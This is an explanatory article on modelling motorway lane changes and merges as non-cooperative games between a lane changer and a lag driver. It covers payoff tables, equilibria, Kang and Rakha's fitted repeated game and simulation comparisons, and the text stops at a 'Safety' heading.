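# Modelling lane changing between vehicles as a non-cooperative game: how the model is built, what it assumes and where drivers depart from it

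## Why a lane change can be treated as a game

A lane-changing model is a set of rules or equations that predicts when a driver will change lanes. Traffic engineers use these models in traffic simulators, and developers of automated vehicles use them to decide when a car may change lanes. Drivers change lanes infrequently, but Ji and Levinson, in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, report that lane changes account for 5% of all crashes and 7% of road deaths. Since the 1990s some researchers have modelled lane changes with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. The two decision-makers are the lane changer, who wants to move into a gap in the neighbouring lane, and the lag driver, who is directly behind that gap.

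In a simple example, a car on a motorway on-ramp travels at a steady 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and has 150 metres of acceleration lane left, enough for seven and a half seconds. In the lane alongside, the lag driver is 30 metres behind it and travelling at 25 metres per second. A lane change lasts about five seconds, which is the figure *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, 2024) uses in its simulations. If the lag driver keeps a constant speed, the gap will have shrunk to 5 metres by then and will still be closing. If the lag driver brakes gently, at 2 m/s², until the speeds match, the gap will be almost 24 metres. If the lag driver accelerates at 1 m/s², the gap will close completely in a little over four seconds. Whether the lane changer should start now therefore depends on what the lag driver does, and the lag driver's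 best choice depends in turn on whether the lane changer starts.

This merge is a mandatory lane change because the acceleration lane ends. A lane change is mandatory when the route or road layout requires it, and discretionary when the driver makes it to gain speed or comfort, for instance to get out from behind a lorry. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) also mentions forced merging, a category from Ahmed's work in which a driver in heavy congestion moves over although the gap is too short. The categories matter to a game because the consequences of waiting differ. A driver who stays behind the lorry loses a little time, while one who stays on the on-ramp may have to stop at the end of it and then enter fast traffic from a standstill.

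### Models with one decision-maker

Most lane-changing models before the game-theoretic ones described the lane changer's decision and treated the other cars as part of the surroundings. In the simplest approach, gap acceptance, each driver has a critical gap, the shortest gap they will take. In the lane-changing version, described in NPTEL's lecture notes *Microscopic Traffic Flow Modeling*, a driver changes lanes only if the lead gap (to the car ahead in the target lane) and the lag gap (to the car behind in that lane) both exceed their critical values. These values vary between drivers and, for the same driver, with the traffic. Researchers are still refining the approach. *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (2025), for example, treats waiting time as an influence on the decision and finds that the number of gaps a driver has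 already rejected is a reasonable stand-in for it.

Rule-based models treat the gap check as one step in a longer sequence of decisions. Gipps (1986), in *A model for the structure of lane-changing decisions*, arranged the decisions that precede a lane change in a hierarchy, for simulations of city streets where signals, obstructions and heavy vehicles all affect the choice. Gipps thought the order of the decisions was crucial but the formula behind each could be replaced. According to Jin et al. (2018), the model usually checks first whether there is enough reason to change lanes and, if so, whether the gap is acceptable. The result is a yes or a no, whereas discrete-choice models give a probability. Ahmed, for example, let critical gaps vary between drivers according to a lognormal distribution, so that they cannot be negative.

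MOBIL, which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, works with accelerations instead of gaps. It borrows them from a car-following model, a formula that predicts a driver's acceleration from the driver's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, set out the two conditions that a lane change has to meet. For safety, the lag driver must not have to brake harder than a limit *b* once the lane changer is in front:

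*a′*(lag driver) ≥ −*b*

Here *a′* is the predicted acceleration after the change, and a typical value of *b* is 4 m/s². For the change to be worth making, the lane changer's own acceleration has to improve by more than a small threshold, typically 0.2 m/s²:

*a′*(lane changer) − *a*(lane changer) > threshold

The full version adds the accelerations that neighbouring drivers gain or lose, weighted by a "politeness factor". Treiber and Kesting prefer this to a rule based only on gaps because the gap a lane changer needs depends heavily on differences in speed. The gap must be longer in front of a fast car than in front of a slow one.

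None of these models lets the lag driver choose how to respond to the merging car. With a critical lag gap of 25 metres, a gap-acceptance model accepts the 30-metre gap in the example whether the lag driver is about to brake or accelerate. MOBIL comes closer because it calculates how the lane change will affect the lag driver, but its formula assumes that this driver follows whichever car is in front. The lane-changing rule makes no allowance for a driver who notices the merging car and speeds up to shut it out, or eases off early to let it in. *Pay to change lanes*, a 2019 paper on connected and automated cars, describes earlier models as tending to ignore the competition for space between vehicles, and game-theoretic models as a response to that.

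The effect of this omission depends on the traffic. Kang and Rakha, who argue for the game-theoretic approach, concede that drivers seldom compete openly for a gap. A model with one decision-maker may lose very little accuracy where gaps are long or where lag drivers nearly always make room. It is likely to do worst in tight merges like the one above.

### Kita's merging game

Hideyuki Kita brought game theory to this problem in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (1999). Kita observed that many earlier studies had considered how through traffic influences a merging car, but not how the merging car influences through traffic. Drivers in the outermost through lane often make room for a merging car, so Kita wanted one model that covered both drivers' behaviour. In this model, the merging driver either merges or stays in the acceleration lane, and the through driver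 either gives way or does not. Each tries to take the best action for themselves while forecasting what the other will do. Kita used videotaped merges as a case study.

"Giving way" here meant that the through driver moved into the next lane, though many later authors use it to mean braking. Kang and Rakha leave the through driver's lane change out of their game, arguing that through drivers make it well before the merging section and so never interact with the merging car.

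Kita called the model a two-person non-zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, such as a bet, one player gains whatever the other loses. Two drivers on a collision course can both lose, and both are better off if they avoid the collision. Kita (1997), a conference version titled *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, adds that the game has mixed strategies, so a driver may choose each action with some probability. Kita based the payoffs on the driving situation. KAKEN's *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, a grant report that lists the 1999 paper among its publications, gives time to collision as the main example of the conditions that affect drivers' decisions. Arbis and Dixit (2019), in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing*, add that Kita also used the time left before the acceleration lane ends.

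Both times are easy to calculate if nobody changes speed. In the example, the lag driver closes 30 metres at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is six seconds, and the time remaining is seven and a half. Kita assumed constant speeds during the merge, which Kang and Rakha call unrealistic. The assumption is easier to defend for a through driver who moves aside than for one who brakes, but merging drivers change speed too. Arbis and Dixit used data from NGSIM, a US government programme that recorded freeway traffic in 2005, and had to drop remaining time as a variable because a large proportion of the merging cars were slowing sharply. At the same rate of deceleration, those cars would have stopped before reaching the end of the lane.

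Kang and Rakha also object that Kita assumed perfect information, which they take to mean that every player immediately knows their own utility and everything that has happened so far. Drivers who rely on their eyes cannot be expected to know that much. Bitar, Solernou Crusat, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, describe the same model as a game of complete information, which in game theory means that each player knows the other's payoffs. Arbis and Dixit classify Kita's model as a game in which both drivers choose at the same moment, so perfect information, which concerns moves already made, fits it poorly. According to Ji and Levinson, most of the models that followed Kita's kept two players, two actions for each and complete information.

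### The game on one table

A small table shows how such a game works. The lane changer can merge now or wait for the lag driver to pass. The lag driver can yield by easing off or hold by keeping the gap closed. Each cell gives the lane changer's payoff, then the lag driver's. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Lag driver yields | Lag driver holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer merges** | 3, 1 | −5, −4 |
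| **Lane changer waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

The players are the two drivers, and an action is one of the choices open to a player. Utility, or payoff, is the number the model assigns to an outcome for one player, and it is higher for outcomes that player prefers. If the lane changer merges into a gap that the lag driver has opened, the lane changer's payoff is 3 and the lag driver's is 1, because slowing down to let a car in is tolerable. If the lane changer merges while the lag driver keeps the gap closed, the result is hard braking or a crash, and the payoffs are −5 for the lane changer and −4 for the lag driver. If the lane changer stays in lane, the lag driver gets 2, their highest payoff, for carrying on undisturbed and 0 for slowing down needlessly.

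A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest utility, given the other player's action. If the lag driver yields, the lane changer gets 3 by merging and 0 by waiting, so merging is the best response. If the lag driver holds, the lane changer gets −5 by merging and 0 by waiting, so waiting is the best response. For the lag driver, yielding is the best response to a merge (1 versus −4), and holding is the best response to a wait (2 versus 0).

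A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. The table has two equilibria, merge/yield and wait/hold. In merge/yield, the lane changer would fall from 3 to 0 by waiting, and the lag driver from 1 to −4 by holding. In wait/hold, the lane changer would fall from 0 to −5 by merging, and the lag driver from 2 to 0 by yielding. The other two cells are not equilibria. In merge/hold, the lane changer would gain by waiting, or the lag driver by yielding. In wait/yield, the lane changer would gain by merging, or the lag driver by holding.

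So the theory predicts that one driver goes first and the other gives way, but not which driver goes first. The drivers also prefer different outcomes, with the lane changer preferring merge/yield (3 against 0) and the lag driver preferring wait/hold (2 against 1). Modellers who want a single prediction have to add an assumption, such as that one driver commits first, that drivers choose with probabilities or make errors, or that they reason only a few steps about each other.

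This problem arises only in tight gaps. If the lag driver is 150 metres back, merging is safe whatever the lag driver does. The −5 payoff becomes positive, so merging is the lane changer's best response to both of the lag driver's actions, and the lane changer merges in the only remaining equilibrium. A much simpler gap-acceptance model would give the same answer.

### What "non-cooperative" means

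A game is non-cooperative when the players choose separately and cannot make binding agreements. Two automated cars that could negotiate a price for the gap and enforce the deal would be playing a cooperative game. The players in a non-cooperative game can be selfish or considerate. In the table, the lag driver yields to a merging car only because a payoff of 1 is better than −4, but a modeller could instead write a utility that rises when the other driver gets where they want to go. The definitions of best response and equilibrium would not change.

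Researchers use "cooperative" inconsistently, which makes some papers confusing to compare. Ji and Levinson call drivers cooperative when they act to benefit traffic as a whole and non-cooperative when they act to benefit only themselves. Kang and Rakha describe merging and yielding as a pair of cooperative actions within a non-cooperative game.

A lane-change model can produce cooperation even when each vehicle pursues only its own payoff. Bitar and colleagues showed this by simulating a game in which the main-lane vehicle chose first. On average, the main-lane vehicle let the other vehicle in and the other took the gap in 44% of interactions. In 53%, the main-lane vehicle blocked and the other waited. The other vehicle ignored an offered gap in 1.6% of interactions and pushed into a blocked one in 1.1%. These figures follow from the payoffs that Bitar and colleagues specified and are not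 evidence of how people drive.

### Assumptions that evidence can test

To use an equilibrium as a prediction about real drivers, a modeller in the tradition of Kita usually assumes four things:

- each driver maximises a stable utility;
- each knows the other's payoffs;
- each forms correct expectations about what the other will do;
- the two do not communicate.

The claim about utility is testable because it requires the utility to be "stable". Researchers can see what drivers do but, as Ji and Levinson point out, not the considerations behind it. With a free choice of numbers, anyone can find a utility that explains a single merge after the fact, so a utility fitted to some merges must also predict others. Ji and Levinson doubt that drivers calculate at all, and think that they act on experience and emotion. The model could still describe their behaviour, since habits can resemble the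 results of a calculation, but the resemblance may not hold in unfamiliar situations.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, described what knowledge is enough to guarantee an equilibrium. They call a player rational if the player maximises utility given their own beliefs, and they call the probabilities a player assigns to the other's actions a conjecture. If two players both know the payoffs of the game, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. If each player already knows what the other has chosen, they only need to be rational and know their own payoffs for their choices to form an equilibrium. A lane changer who sees the lag car drop back is nearly in this second situation, and doesn't need to know what the lag driver wants.

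Aumann and Brandenburger stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. A long series of recorded merges that all end in merge/yield or wait/hold is therefore consistent with the assumptions about knowledge but does not confirm them.

Wrong expectations can lead to a bad outcome even when both drivers are rational and know all the payoffs. In the table, merging has the higher expected payoff for the lane changer if they put the chance of the lag driver yielding above five in eight. Yielding has the higher expected payoff for the lag driver if they put the chance of a merge above two in seven. Suppose the lane changer is 80% sure that the lag driver will yield, while the lag driver sees only a 10% chance of a merge. The lane changer merges, the lag driver does not yield, and they reach the worst outcome in the table, although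 each made the best choice given their beliefs. Arbis and Dixit criticise Nash solutions on this point because drivers misjudge one another and often have an imperfect view.

The assumption that drivers do not communicate is false in many merges, where the lane changer indicates and the lag driver may flash the headlights or wave. It is also the easiest assumption to drop, because non-cooperative game theory allows signals. Bitar and colleagues note that few game models of driving include them. In the game of *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, the lane changer first decides whether to indicate or to force the way in without warning. In the simulations, the lane changer did better and both vehicles were safer when signalling was optional than when it was compulsory.

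## Setting up the game: players, actions, order of moves and time

Before writing any payoffs, the modeller of a merging game must decide which drivers are players, what each can do, whether one moves first, what they know about each other and how often they choose. The simplest design is a two-by-two table with a single round of play. Most later models change at least one part of this design, which usually requires more data or computing time.

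### Who plays

The game usually has two players, the lane changer and the lag driver, because the lag driver's response matters most to the lane changer and the game grows quickly with each extra player. If each driver has two actions, two drivers have four possible outcomes and five drivers have 32. Every player needs a payoff for every outcome, so the modeller has to justify eight numbers for two drivers and 160 for five.

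A neighbouring car can affect the game without its driver being a player. Kang and Rakha include the position and speed of the lead car, the one ahead of the gap, in the lane changer's payoffs but give its driver no choices. This is reasonable as long as the lead driver has no reason to react to a car merging behind. Leaving out the car behind the lag driver is harder to defend, because that car may be so close that the lag driver does not dare to brake.

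A two-player model also needs a rule for when two drivers are in a game. Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues tested three merging games in one traffic simulator in *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation* (2021). They treated two cars as players only when they were within 61 metres of each other, a limit taken from a 2007 merging game by Liu and colleagues. Arbis and Dixit also need such a rule to decide which recorded merges count as interactions.

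On a busy ramp, one lag driver may face two merging cars at once, and a pair of two-player games can then produce contradictory actions for that driver. Solernou and colleagues resolve this with two cautious rules, neither of which is the solution of a three-player game. In one of their games, a lag driver who yields to a second merging car yields to both, and the second game can never make that driver block. In another, the lag driver takes the lowest of the accelerations calculated in the separate games.

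### What each driver can do

Liu and colleagues gave the lane changer two actions, changing lanes immediately or waiting for the next gap, and gave the lag driver the choice of yielding or blocking. Kang and Rakha added a third action for the lane changer, overtaking the car alongside and merging further ahead. In congestion, merging cars often travel faster than those in the main lane, and some drivers reject the first gap and take one nearer the end of the acceleration lane. A model without this third action would have to misclassify those drivers as changing immediately or waiting.

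Researchers disagree about whether a model should let the lag driver move over a lane, as Kita's does. Kang and Rakha exclude this action because they think it happens too early to count as interaction. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (2024) instead treats these lane changes as reactions to the merging car and models them with data from eight on-ramp sites in the United States. Even if Kang and Rakha are right about the timing, the exclusion limits their model to lag drivers who could not or would not move over, and these drivers may yield more or less readily than drivers in general.

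The largest action sets let a driver choose an acceleration instead of a named action. Yu, Tseng and Langari (2018) built a game of this kind. Solernou and colleagues reproduced it with accelerations from −4.6 to 3.5 m/s² in steps of 0.1, which gives each car 82 choices. The lane changer also decides whether to merge. The modeller doesn't have to define "yielding", because a lag driver can ease off a little or a lot. But the game takes longer to solve. Simulating an hour of traffic took 154 seconds with this game and less than 10 with any of the others.

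### Who moves first

In a simultaneous game, neither driver knows the other's choice when making their own, even if they do not act at the same instant. In a sequential game, one driver acts first, and the other sees the action and responds.

With the payoffs in the illustrative table, the order of moves determines the outcome. If the lane changer moves first and merges, the lag driver will yield, because 1 is better than −4. The lane changer then gets 3, compared with 0 for waiting, and so chooses to merge. If the lag driver moves first, holding makes the lane changer wait and gives the lag driver 2, while yielding leads the lane changer to merge and gives the lag driver 1, so the lag driver holds. Each driver gets their preferred outcome by moving first. A sequential game therefore avoids the problem of two equilibria, but the modeller in effect chooses between them by deciding who moves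 first.

Moving first is an advantage only if the driver cannot take the move back. Indicating does not commit a lane changer to the merge, but the driver is more or less committed once the front wheels have crossed the line. A lag driver who accelerates to close the gap can still brake a second later. A simultaneous game therefore seems to better describe the early part of a merge, when both drivers are watching and adjusting, and a sequential game the end. Kang and Rakha use simultaneous games, as do Arbis and Dixit, who contrast theirs with a sequential game of overtaking by Barmpounakis and colleagues (2016).

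A model can also specify the order of moves separately from what the drivers see. *Prediction of driving behavior in cooperative guidance and control* describes two vehicles, each controlled jointly by a driver and an automated system, one of which must eventually change lanes. It models their encounter as a sequential game with imperfect information, because neither can predict the other perfectly. In such a game, the driver who moves second may still be unsure what the first driver has done.

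### What the drivers know about each other

A lane changer can see where the lag car is but may not know whether its driver is patient. The lane changer then doesn't know the lag driver's payoffs, so the game is one of incomplete information, unlike Kita's. John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to turn such a game into one that the usual methods can solve. The modeller lists the types of opponent a player might face and gives each type its own payoffs and a probability. The game then starts with an imaginary move by chance, which picks the opponent's type. The opponent knows their own type, while the player knows only the probabilities and chooses the action that is best on average.

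The lag driver in the table could be one of two types, for instance. An ordinary lag driver has the payoffs shown there, and will yield to a merging car. A determined one dislikes losing a place so much that yielding to a merge is worth −5 instead of 1. Since a forced merge costs this driver only −4, the determined type holds whatever happens. Let *p* be the probability that the lag driver is determined. If ordinary drivers respond to a merge by yielding, the lane changer's expected payoff from merging is

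3(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 3 − 8*p*

and waiting is worth 0. Merging pays only if *p* is below three in eight. Above that, the equilibrium in which the lane changer merges disappears, even though most lag drivers may still be willing to yield. Below it, the equilibrium in which the lane changer waits and both types hold survives alongside the merging one. The transformation therefore deals with uncertainty about payoffs but does not tell the modeller which of two equilibria to expect.

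Kang and Rakha report that *Modeling Lane-Changing Behavior in a Connected Environment* (Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar, 2015) applied the transformation to both mandatory and discretionary lane changes. In a connected environment, vehicles exchange data by radio. A message can give another car's exact speed and position, but it reveals the driver's payoffs only if it includes something about the driver's intentions, so the types remain useful. They are difficult to choose in practice because the modeller has to decide how many types there are, what each wants and how common each is without having seen a lag driver's payoffs, and several such sets of types may fit recorded merges about equally well.

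Yu, Tseng and Langari deal with unknown opponents differently. Each car in their game has a level of aggressiveness, which the other car estimates and revises during the encounter. A lane changer might learn this way from a lag car that fails to slow down. Solernou and colleagues simplified the game by letting each car read the other's true aggressiveness, so their simulations of it do not test the learning.

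### One decision, repeated decisions or continuous control

The simplest way to model time is to have the drivers decide only once. In the game by Liu and colleagues, they play as soon as they are in range and then carry out their choices. Each merge supplies one pair of choices, which makes the model easy to estimate, and those choices cannot change from one moment to the next. But neither driver can reconsider after a wrong prediction, such as when the lane changer expects to be let in and the lag driver speeds up. Solernou and colleagues added a time limit of five seconds to find a suitable gap, and made the pair play again if braking traffic ahead had stopped the lane changer from acting.

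In the second treatment, drivers decide again at short intervals. Kang and Rakha (2017), in *Game Theoretical Approach to Model Decision Making for Merging Maneuvers*, modelled a merge as a sequence of games that continues until a decision is made, and reported 84% correct predictions. Kang and Rakha (2018), in *Modeling Driver Merging Behavior*, turned the sequence into what they call a repeated game, in which earlier rounds affect the present one. In the dissertation *Enhancing Freeway Merge Section Operations via Vehicle Connectivity* (2019), Kang explains that the repeated game assumes drivers competing for a gap want to keep to their first decision unless the situation changes significantly. Experiments with pairs of human drivers can test how often drivers revise their decisions.

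Kang and Rakha's model is a "repeated game" in a slightly different sense from the usual one in game theory. Usually, players look ahead, and one may cooperate now because the other could retaliate in a later round. Drivers in this model do not yield now in the hope of a favour later. They add up the payoffs of earlier rounds, which makes their decisions steadier.

The third treatment replaces separate rounds with continuous control over a moving horizon. The vehicle predicts what will happen over the next few seconds under different plans, chooses the best plan and carries out only the first part of it, then measures the traffic again and repeats the process. Wang, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2015) designed such a method for automated vehicles in *Game theoretic approach for predictive lane-changing and car-following control*. Each plan combines a discrete sequence of lanes with a continuous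 course of acceleration, and the method evaluates the two together. A car can therefore speed up now to open a better gap in four seconds. A game with the actions "merge" and "wait" cannot represent such a plan, and needs a separate formula to turn "wait" into an acceleration.

Planning several steps ahead takes more computing time. If a vehicle has three options at each of five steps, it has 243 possible plans. Two vehicles have 59,049 combinations of plans, and three have more than 14 million. *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding* (2023) lists sequences of decisions, such as accelerating or changing lanes, for the automated vehicle and its neighbours, then simulates the combinations forward and scores the results. Continuous accelerations make the problem harder. Ladino and Wang, in *Game Theoretic Lane Change Strategy for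 Cooperative Vehicles*, call the computing load of a joint lane-and-acceleration approach daunting for real-time use. Hierarchical planners reduce this load by choosing the manoeuvre first and working out the exact motion afterwards.

### A worked case: Kang and Rakha's merging game

Kang and Rakha's 2020 model is useful to follow in detail because they published the formulas and fitted values, and compared single and repeated play on the same recordings. The lane changer can change lanes, wait for the lag car to pass, or overtake, and the lag driver can yield or block. Kang and Rakha sort the six outcomes by whether the two actions are compatible.

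| | Lag driver yields | Lag driver blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer changes** | Cooperative | Competitive |
| **Lane changer waits** | Cars waste time (competitive) | Cooperative |
| **Lane changer overtakes** | Cooperative | Neither |

The players move simultaneously. The game begins when the lane changer reaches the start of the acceleration lane, and a new game begins whenever a different car becomes the lead or lag car, for instance when the lag car passes the lane changer.

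The main ingredient of the payoffs is a safety score, *A*, for a pair of cars. It combines time to collision (*TTC*) with headway (*h*), the time the rear car needs to cover the distance to the front car:

*A* = ½ [tanh(*TTC*/*t* − 1) + tanh(*h*/*t* − 1)]

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The safe time *t* is the shorter of three seconds and the time left before the end of the acceleration lane. If the rear car is not closing on the front one, the time to collision is undefined and the formula uses 1 for the first term. Kang and Rakha included both measures because following very closely at the same speed is potentially dangerous even when no collision is in prospect.

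In the motorway example, the time to collision is 6 seconds and the headway, ignoring the length of the cars, is 1.2 seconds, so *A* is about 0.11. If the lag car is 10 metres behind at the same speeds, *A* falls to −0.51.

The lane changer's safety payoff for changing lanes is the average of two such scores, one with the lead car and one with the lag car. The payoff for waiting is the negative of the score with the lag car, and the payoff for overtaking is the negative of the score with the lead car. The lag driver's safety payoff is *A* for yielding and −*A* for blocking. A lag driver at a comfortable distance therefore tends to yield, while one who is near and approaching fast tends to block, since yielding would mean hard braking.

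The lane changer's payoff for changing lanes has a second term, which depends on the distance left in the acceleration lane. Kang and Rakha treat the end of the lane as a stationary car and calculate the distance needed to approach it safely. The term is zero while the remaining distance is longer than this safe distance. Once it is shorter, the term equals the square of the shortfall divided by the safe distance. If the safe distance were 100 metres, the term would be 0.25 with 50 metres left and 0.81 with 10 metres left.

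Each payoff in the table is then a constant plus a weighted sum of these terms, plus a random error. The constants and weights differ from cell to cell, so there are 26 numbers to estimate. These numbers also account for most of how one driver's action affects the other's payoff. For example, the lag driver's safety score for blocking is −*A* whether the lane changer is moving over or waiting, so only the fitted constants and weights distinguish a dangerous block from a harmless one.

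The repeated version plays this game every half second and adds up the payoffs:

*U*(*T*) = *u*(1) + δ*u*(2) + δ²*u*(3) + … + δ^(*T*−1)*u*(*T*)

Here *u*(1) is the payoff in the first round and *U*(*T*) is the total on which the drivers base their choices in round *T*. If δ is above 1, recent rounds count for more. For example, if changing lanes has been better than waiting by one unit in each of four rounds and δ is 1.4, the accumulated advantage is 1 + 1.4 + 1.96 + 2.74, or about 7.1. If the next round favours waiting by one unit, the advantage drops by 3.84 and the decision stays the same. A second such round lowers it by another 5.38 and the decision changes. A single odd reading therefore doesn't change the decision, but a lasting change in the traffic does so after two rounds.

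#### Fitting and testing the model

Kang and Rakha used NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles from 7:50 to 8:35 on a June morning in 2005. They fitted the model to 685 of their 1,504 observations. For each trial set of parameters, a program solved the game for every observation and calculated the equilibrium probability of the two drivers' actual choices. An outer search then adjusted the parameters to bring these probabilities as close to one as possible.

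Kang and Rakha tested the fitted versions on the other 819 observations, which came from the last 15 minutes. That many separate merges would mean nearly 3,300 an hour, more than the 2,400 vehicles an hour they give as the maximum flow of a lane, so a single merge must have produced several observations. Successive moments of a merge resemble each other, so the test contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

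| Version | Correct on fitting data | Correct on test data |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, older payoffs | 74.5% | 75.8% |
| One-shot, new payoffs | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| Repeated, δ = 0.6 | 82.9% | 80.5% |
| Repeated, δ = 0.8 | 83.9% | 82.4% |
| Repeated, δ = 1.0 | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| Repeated, δ = 1.2 | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Repeated, δ = 1.4 | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Repeated, δ = 1.6 | 85.4% | 86.4% |

The figure of about 86% in the paper's abstract refers to the repeated game. The new payoffs improved the results by 12 percentage points over the older ones, but repeating the game brought no improvement. The best repeated version made 107 errors on the test data, compared with 98 for the one-shot version. The repeated game's results also tend to improve as δ rises and the past counts for less, which is consistent with the better result from the one-shot game, which ignores the past.

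An accuracy of 86% is hard to judge without knowing how often each of the six outcomes occurred, which Kang and Rakha do not publish. They say only that the data are unbalanced, because the recordings come from the morning peak, and that drivers usually cooperate. A useful baseline is a forecaster who ignores the traffic and always predicts the most common outcome. If that outcome made up 60% of the observations, the model would make about two thirds fewer errors than this baseline. If it made up 80%, the model would make 30% fewer, and at 86% it would be no better. Anyone fitting a model like this should report how often each outcome occurred.

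The pattern of the predictions is more encouraging. Kang and Rakha varied the speed of the lane changer while the main lane travelled at 80 km/h. With the lag car 10 metres behind, the model predicts that a lane changer who is at least 10 km/h slower will wait and the lag driver will block. If the lane changer is no more than 7 km/h slower, it predicts that they will change lanes and the lag driver will yield. Between those speeds, the lane changer tries to merge and the lag driver blocks. With 20 metres between the cars, the model predicts a change and a yield even when the lane changer is 20 km/h slower. The model sensibly predicts competition where a driver would expect it, in short gaps with a moderate difference in speed. However, a gap-acceptance rule that took speed into account could reproduce much of the lane changer's predicted behaviour.

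#### The comparison in simulation

Kang and Rakha could not demonstrate any benefit from repetition with the recordings, so they looked for one in a simulator. They simulated five cars on a kilometre of motorway with a 250-metre acceleration lane and ran five scenarios with each version of the game. The two versions produced almost identical behaviour in the three cooperative scenarios. In the fourth scenario, the lane changer and the lag driver began by competing, but in the repeated game the lane changer gave up and waited at the third decision. This shows that the game's memory does not force drivers to keep competing.

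The difference appeared in the fifth scenario, where traffic in the main lane travelled at 90 km/h, the lane changer at 75 km/h, and the lag car was only 7.5 metres behind. With the repeated game, the lane changer waited for the lag car to pass and then merged behind it. With the one-shot game, the lane changer ended up in the same gap, but the decision switched back and forth first. Kang and Rakha regard this switching as unrealistic when no other car has intervened, and they are probably right. But they chose the scenario to bring out the difference and did not compare the switching with recorded drivers in a similar position. The simulation supports using a repeated game to make simulated traffic behave steadily, but it is much weaker evidence that human drivers add up the past in this way.

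### How set-up errors appear

The easiest sign to spot is a decision that keeps switching back and forth from step to step. This happens when two outcomes are nearly tied and the game starts afresh at every step, so that a small change in distance changes the decision. Adding up payoffs across steps reduces the switching, as does the simpler method of requiring a minimum advantage before a driver switches. Both methods make the driver slower to respond to real danger. In the example above, the accumulated payoffs take one second to change a decision, and a lag car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 25 metres in that time. The simulator therefore still needs a separate check that the gap is safe before the car moves over, as Kang and Rakha's has.

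Flickering can also occur when the game has two equilibria and the program has no rule for choosing between them, so it may pick a different one each time. Smoothing the payoffs would then hide the problem without solving it.

A less obvious problem is that different actions can look the same in the data. NGSIM recorded positions, so a modeller has to infer what each driver was trying to do. Kang and Rakha classified the lane changer's action by the gap they were heading for and the lag driver's by the spacing between the two cars, then reviewed the classifications and changed those that looked wrong. In their simulator, a lag driver who blocks reduces the spacing, but the spacing can also shrink when the lag driver does nothing. In the motorway example, it falls by 5 metres every second at constant speed, and the lag driver may not have seen the merging car. The label "block" therefore covers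 both drivers who obstruct deliberately and drivers who are not paying attention, and these two groups respond differently to an indicator or to a car edging over.

Kang and Rakha's fitted model never predicted the rare outcome in which the lane changer waits while the lag driver yields. They attribute this to the unbalanced data. Both drivers do sometimes hesitate, and a model that cannot predict this will make merging look smoother than it is.

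In the cell where the lane changer changes lanes and the lag driver yields, the fitted weight on running out of road is 97 when δ is 1.4 and less than 3 when δ is 1.6. It falls from about three and a half times the weight on safety in the same cell to a third of it, yet the two versions differ in accuracy by only half a percentage point. The recordings evidently do not determine how much the end of the lane matters to these drivers, so it would be unwise to read the weights as a description of what they want. A smaller game with fewer parameters might predict equally well and be easier to interpret.

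A third vehicle can also make two others appear to interact. If the lead car brakes lightly and the lag driver brakes to keep a distance from it, the space behind the lane changer grows, and a two-player model counts this as yielding. A model fitted to many such cases will overestimate how willing lag drivers are to make room. This is likely to be common in rush-hour traffic, where cars constantly brake for the car in front. For a visual check of their simulator, Kang and Rakha selected merges without interference from any car beyond the lane changer, the lag car and the lead car, but this doesn't rule out the effect of the lead car's braking. One way to look for the error is to measure how often drivers in the same lane brake by the same amount when nobody is merging.

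Some of a model's errors show up only when it is used to generate traffic rather than explain it. Solernou and colleagues ran three games on a simulated motorway with an acceleration lane of just 40 metres, and compared them with Gipps's lane-changing rules. In average traffic, the one-shot game of Liu and colleagues produced about 427 lane-change crashes in an hour with some 1,900 merges. The turn-taking game of Yu, Tseng and Langari produced about 432, and Kang and Rakha's repeated game about 95. Gipps's rules produced none, but also let fewer cars through. Crash rates this high don't occur on real roads, so they are evidence about the models and how the simulator used them.

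Solernou and colleagues attribute the differences largely to how the games are set up. Drivers in the one-shot game cannot correct a bad decision. The turn-taking game has no term for the end of the acceleration lane, so a lane changer can delay until only a dangerous merge is left. Kang and Rakha's game is repeated and accounts for the end of the lane. The comparison does not isolate the effect of either feature, because the games also differ in their actions and payoffs, and only Kang and Rakha's had parameters fitted to NGSIM data. The simulator also contributed to the crashes, because in the repeated games a car that reached the end of the lane still wanting to merge did so even if it was dangerous. Solernou and colleagues also supplied some details of how drivers accelerate, which Kang and Rakha had left out.

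On a simulated copy of Interstate 80 in California, a longer road for which NGSIM recordings exist, Kang and Rakha's game came close to Gipps's rules and produced almost no crashes, while the other two games still produced them often. In all of the models, cars tried to merge as soon as the rules allowed, whereas most of the recorded drivers used the whole acceleration lane and merged smoothly. A game that starts at the beginning of the lane and offers "change now" as an action makes early merging likely whenever the gap is acceptable. To reproduce the recorded behaviour, a model would need to give drivers a reason to delay merging into an acceptable gap, such as the chance to match speeds first.

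## Writing the utilities: safety, progress and traffic rules

Most modellers score each outcome of the game separately for safety, progress and obedience to traffic rules, then combine the scores into the single utility that the game needs. Lin and Tian (2025) write in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that a utility for changing lanes on a highway may penalise sudden braking, short following distances and a high risk of collision, and reward overtaking and keeping up speed. Some modellers add comfort, usually as a penalty on acceleration. Mistakes in either step are easy to miss, because a game with badly written utilities still has a solution.

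### Safety

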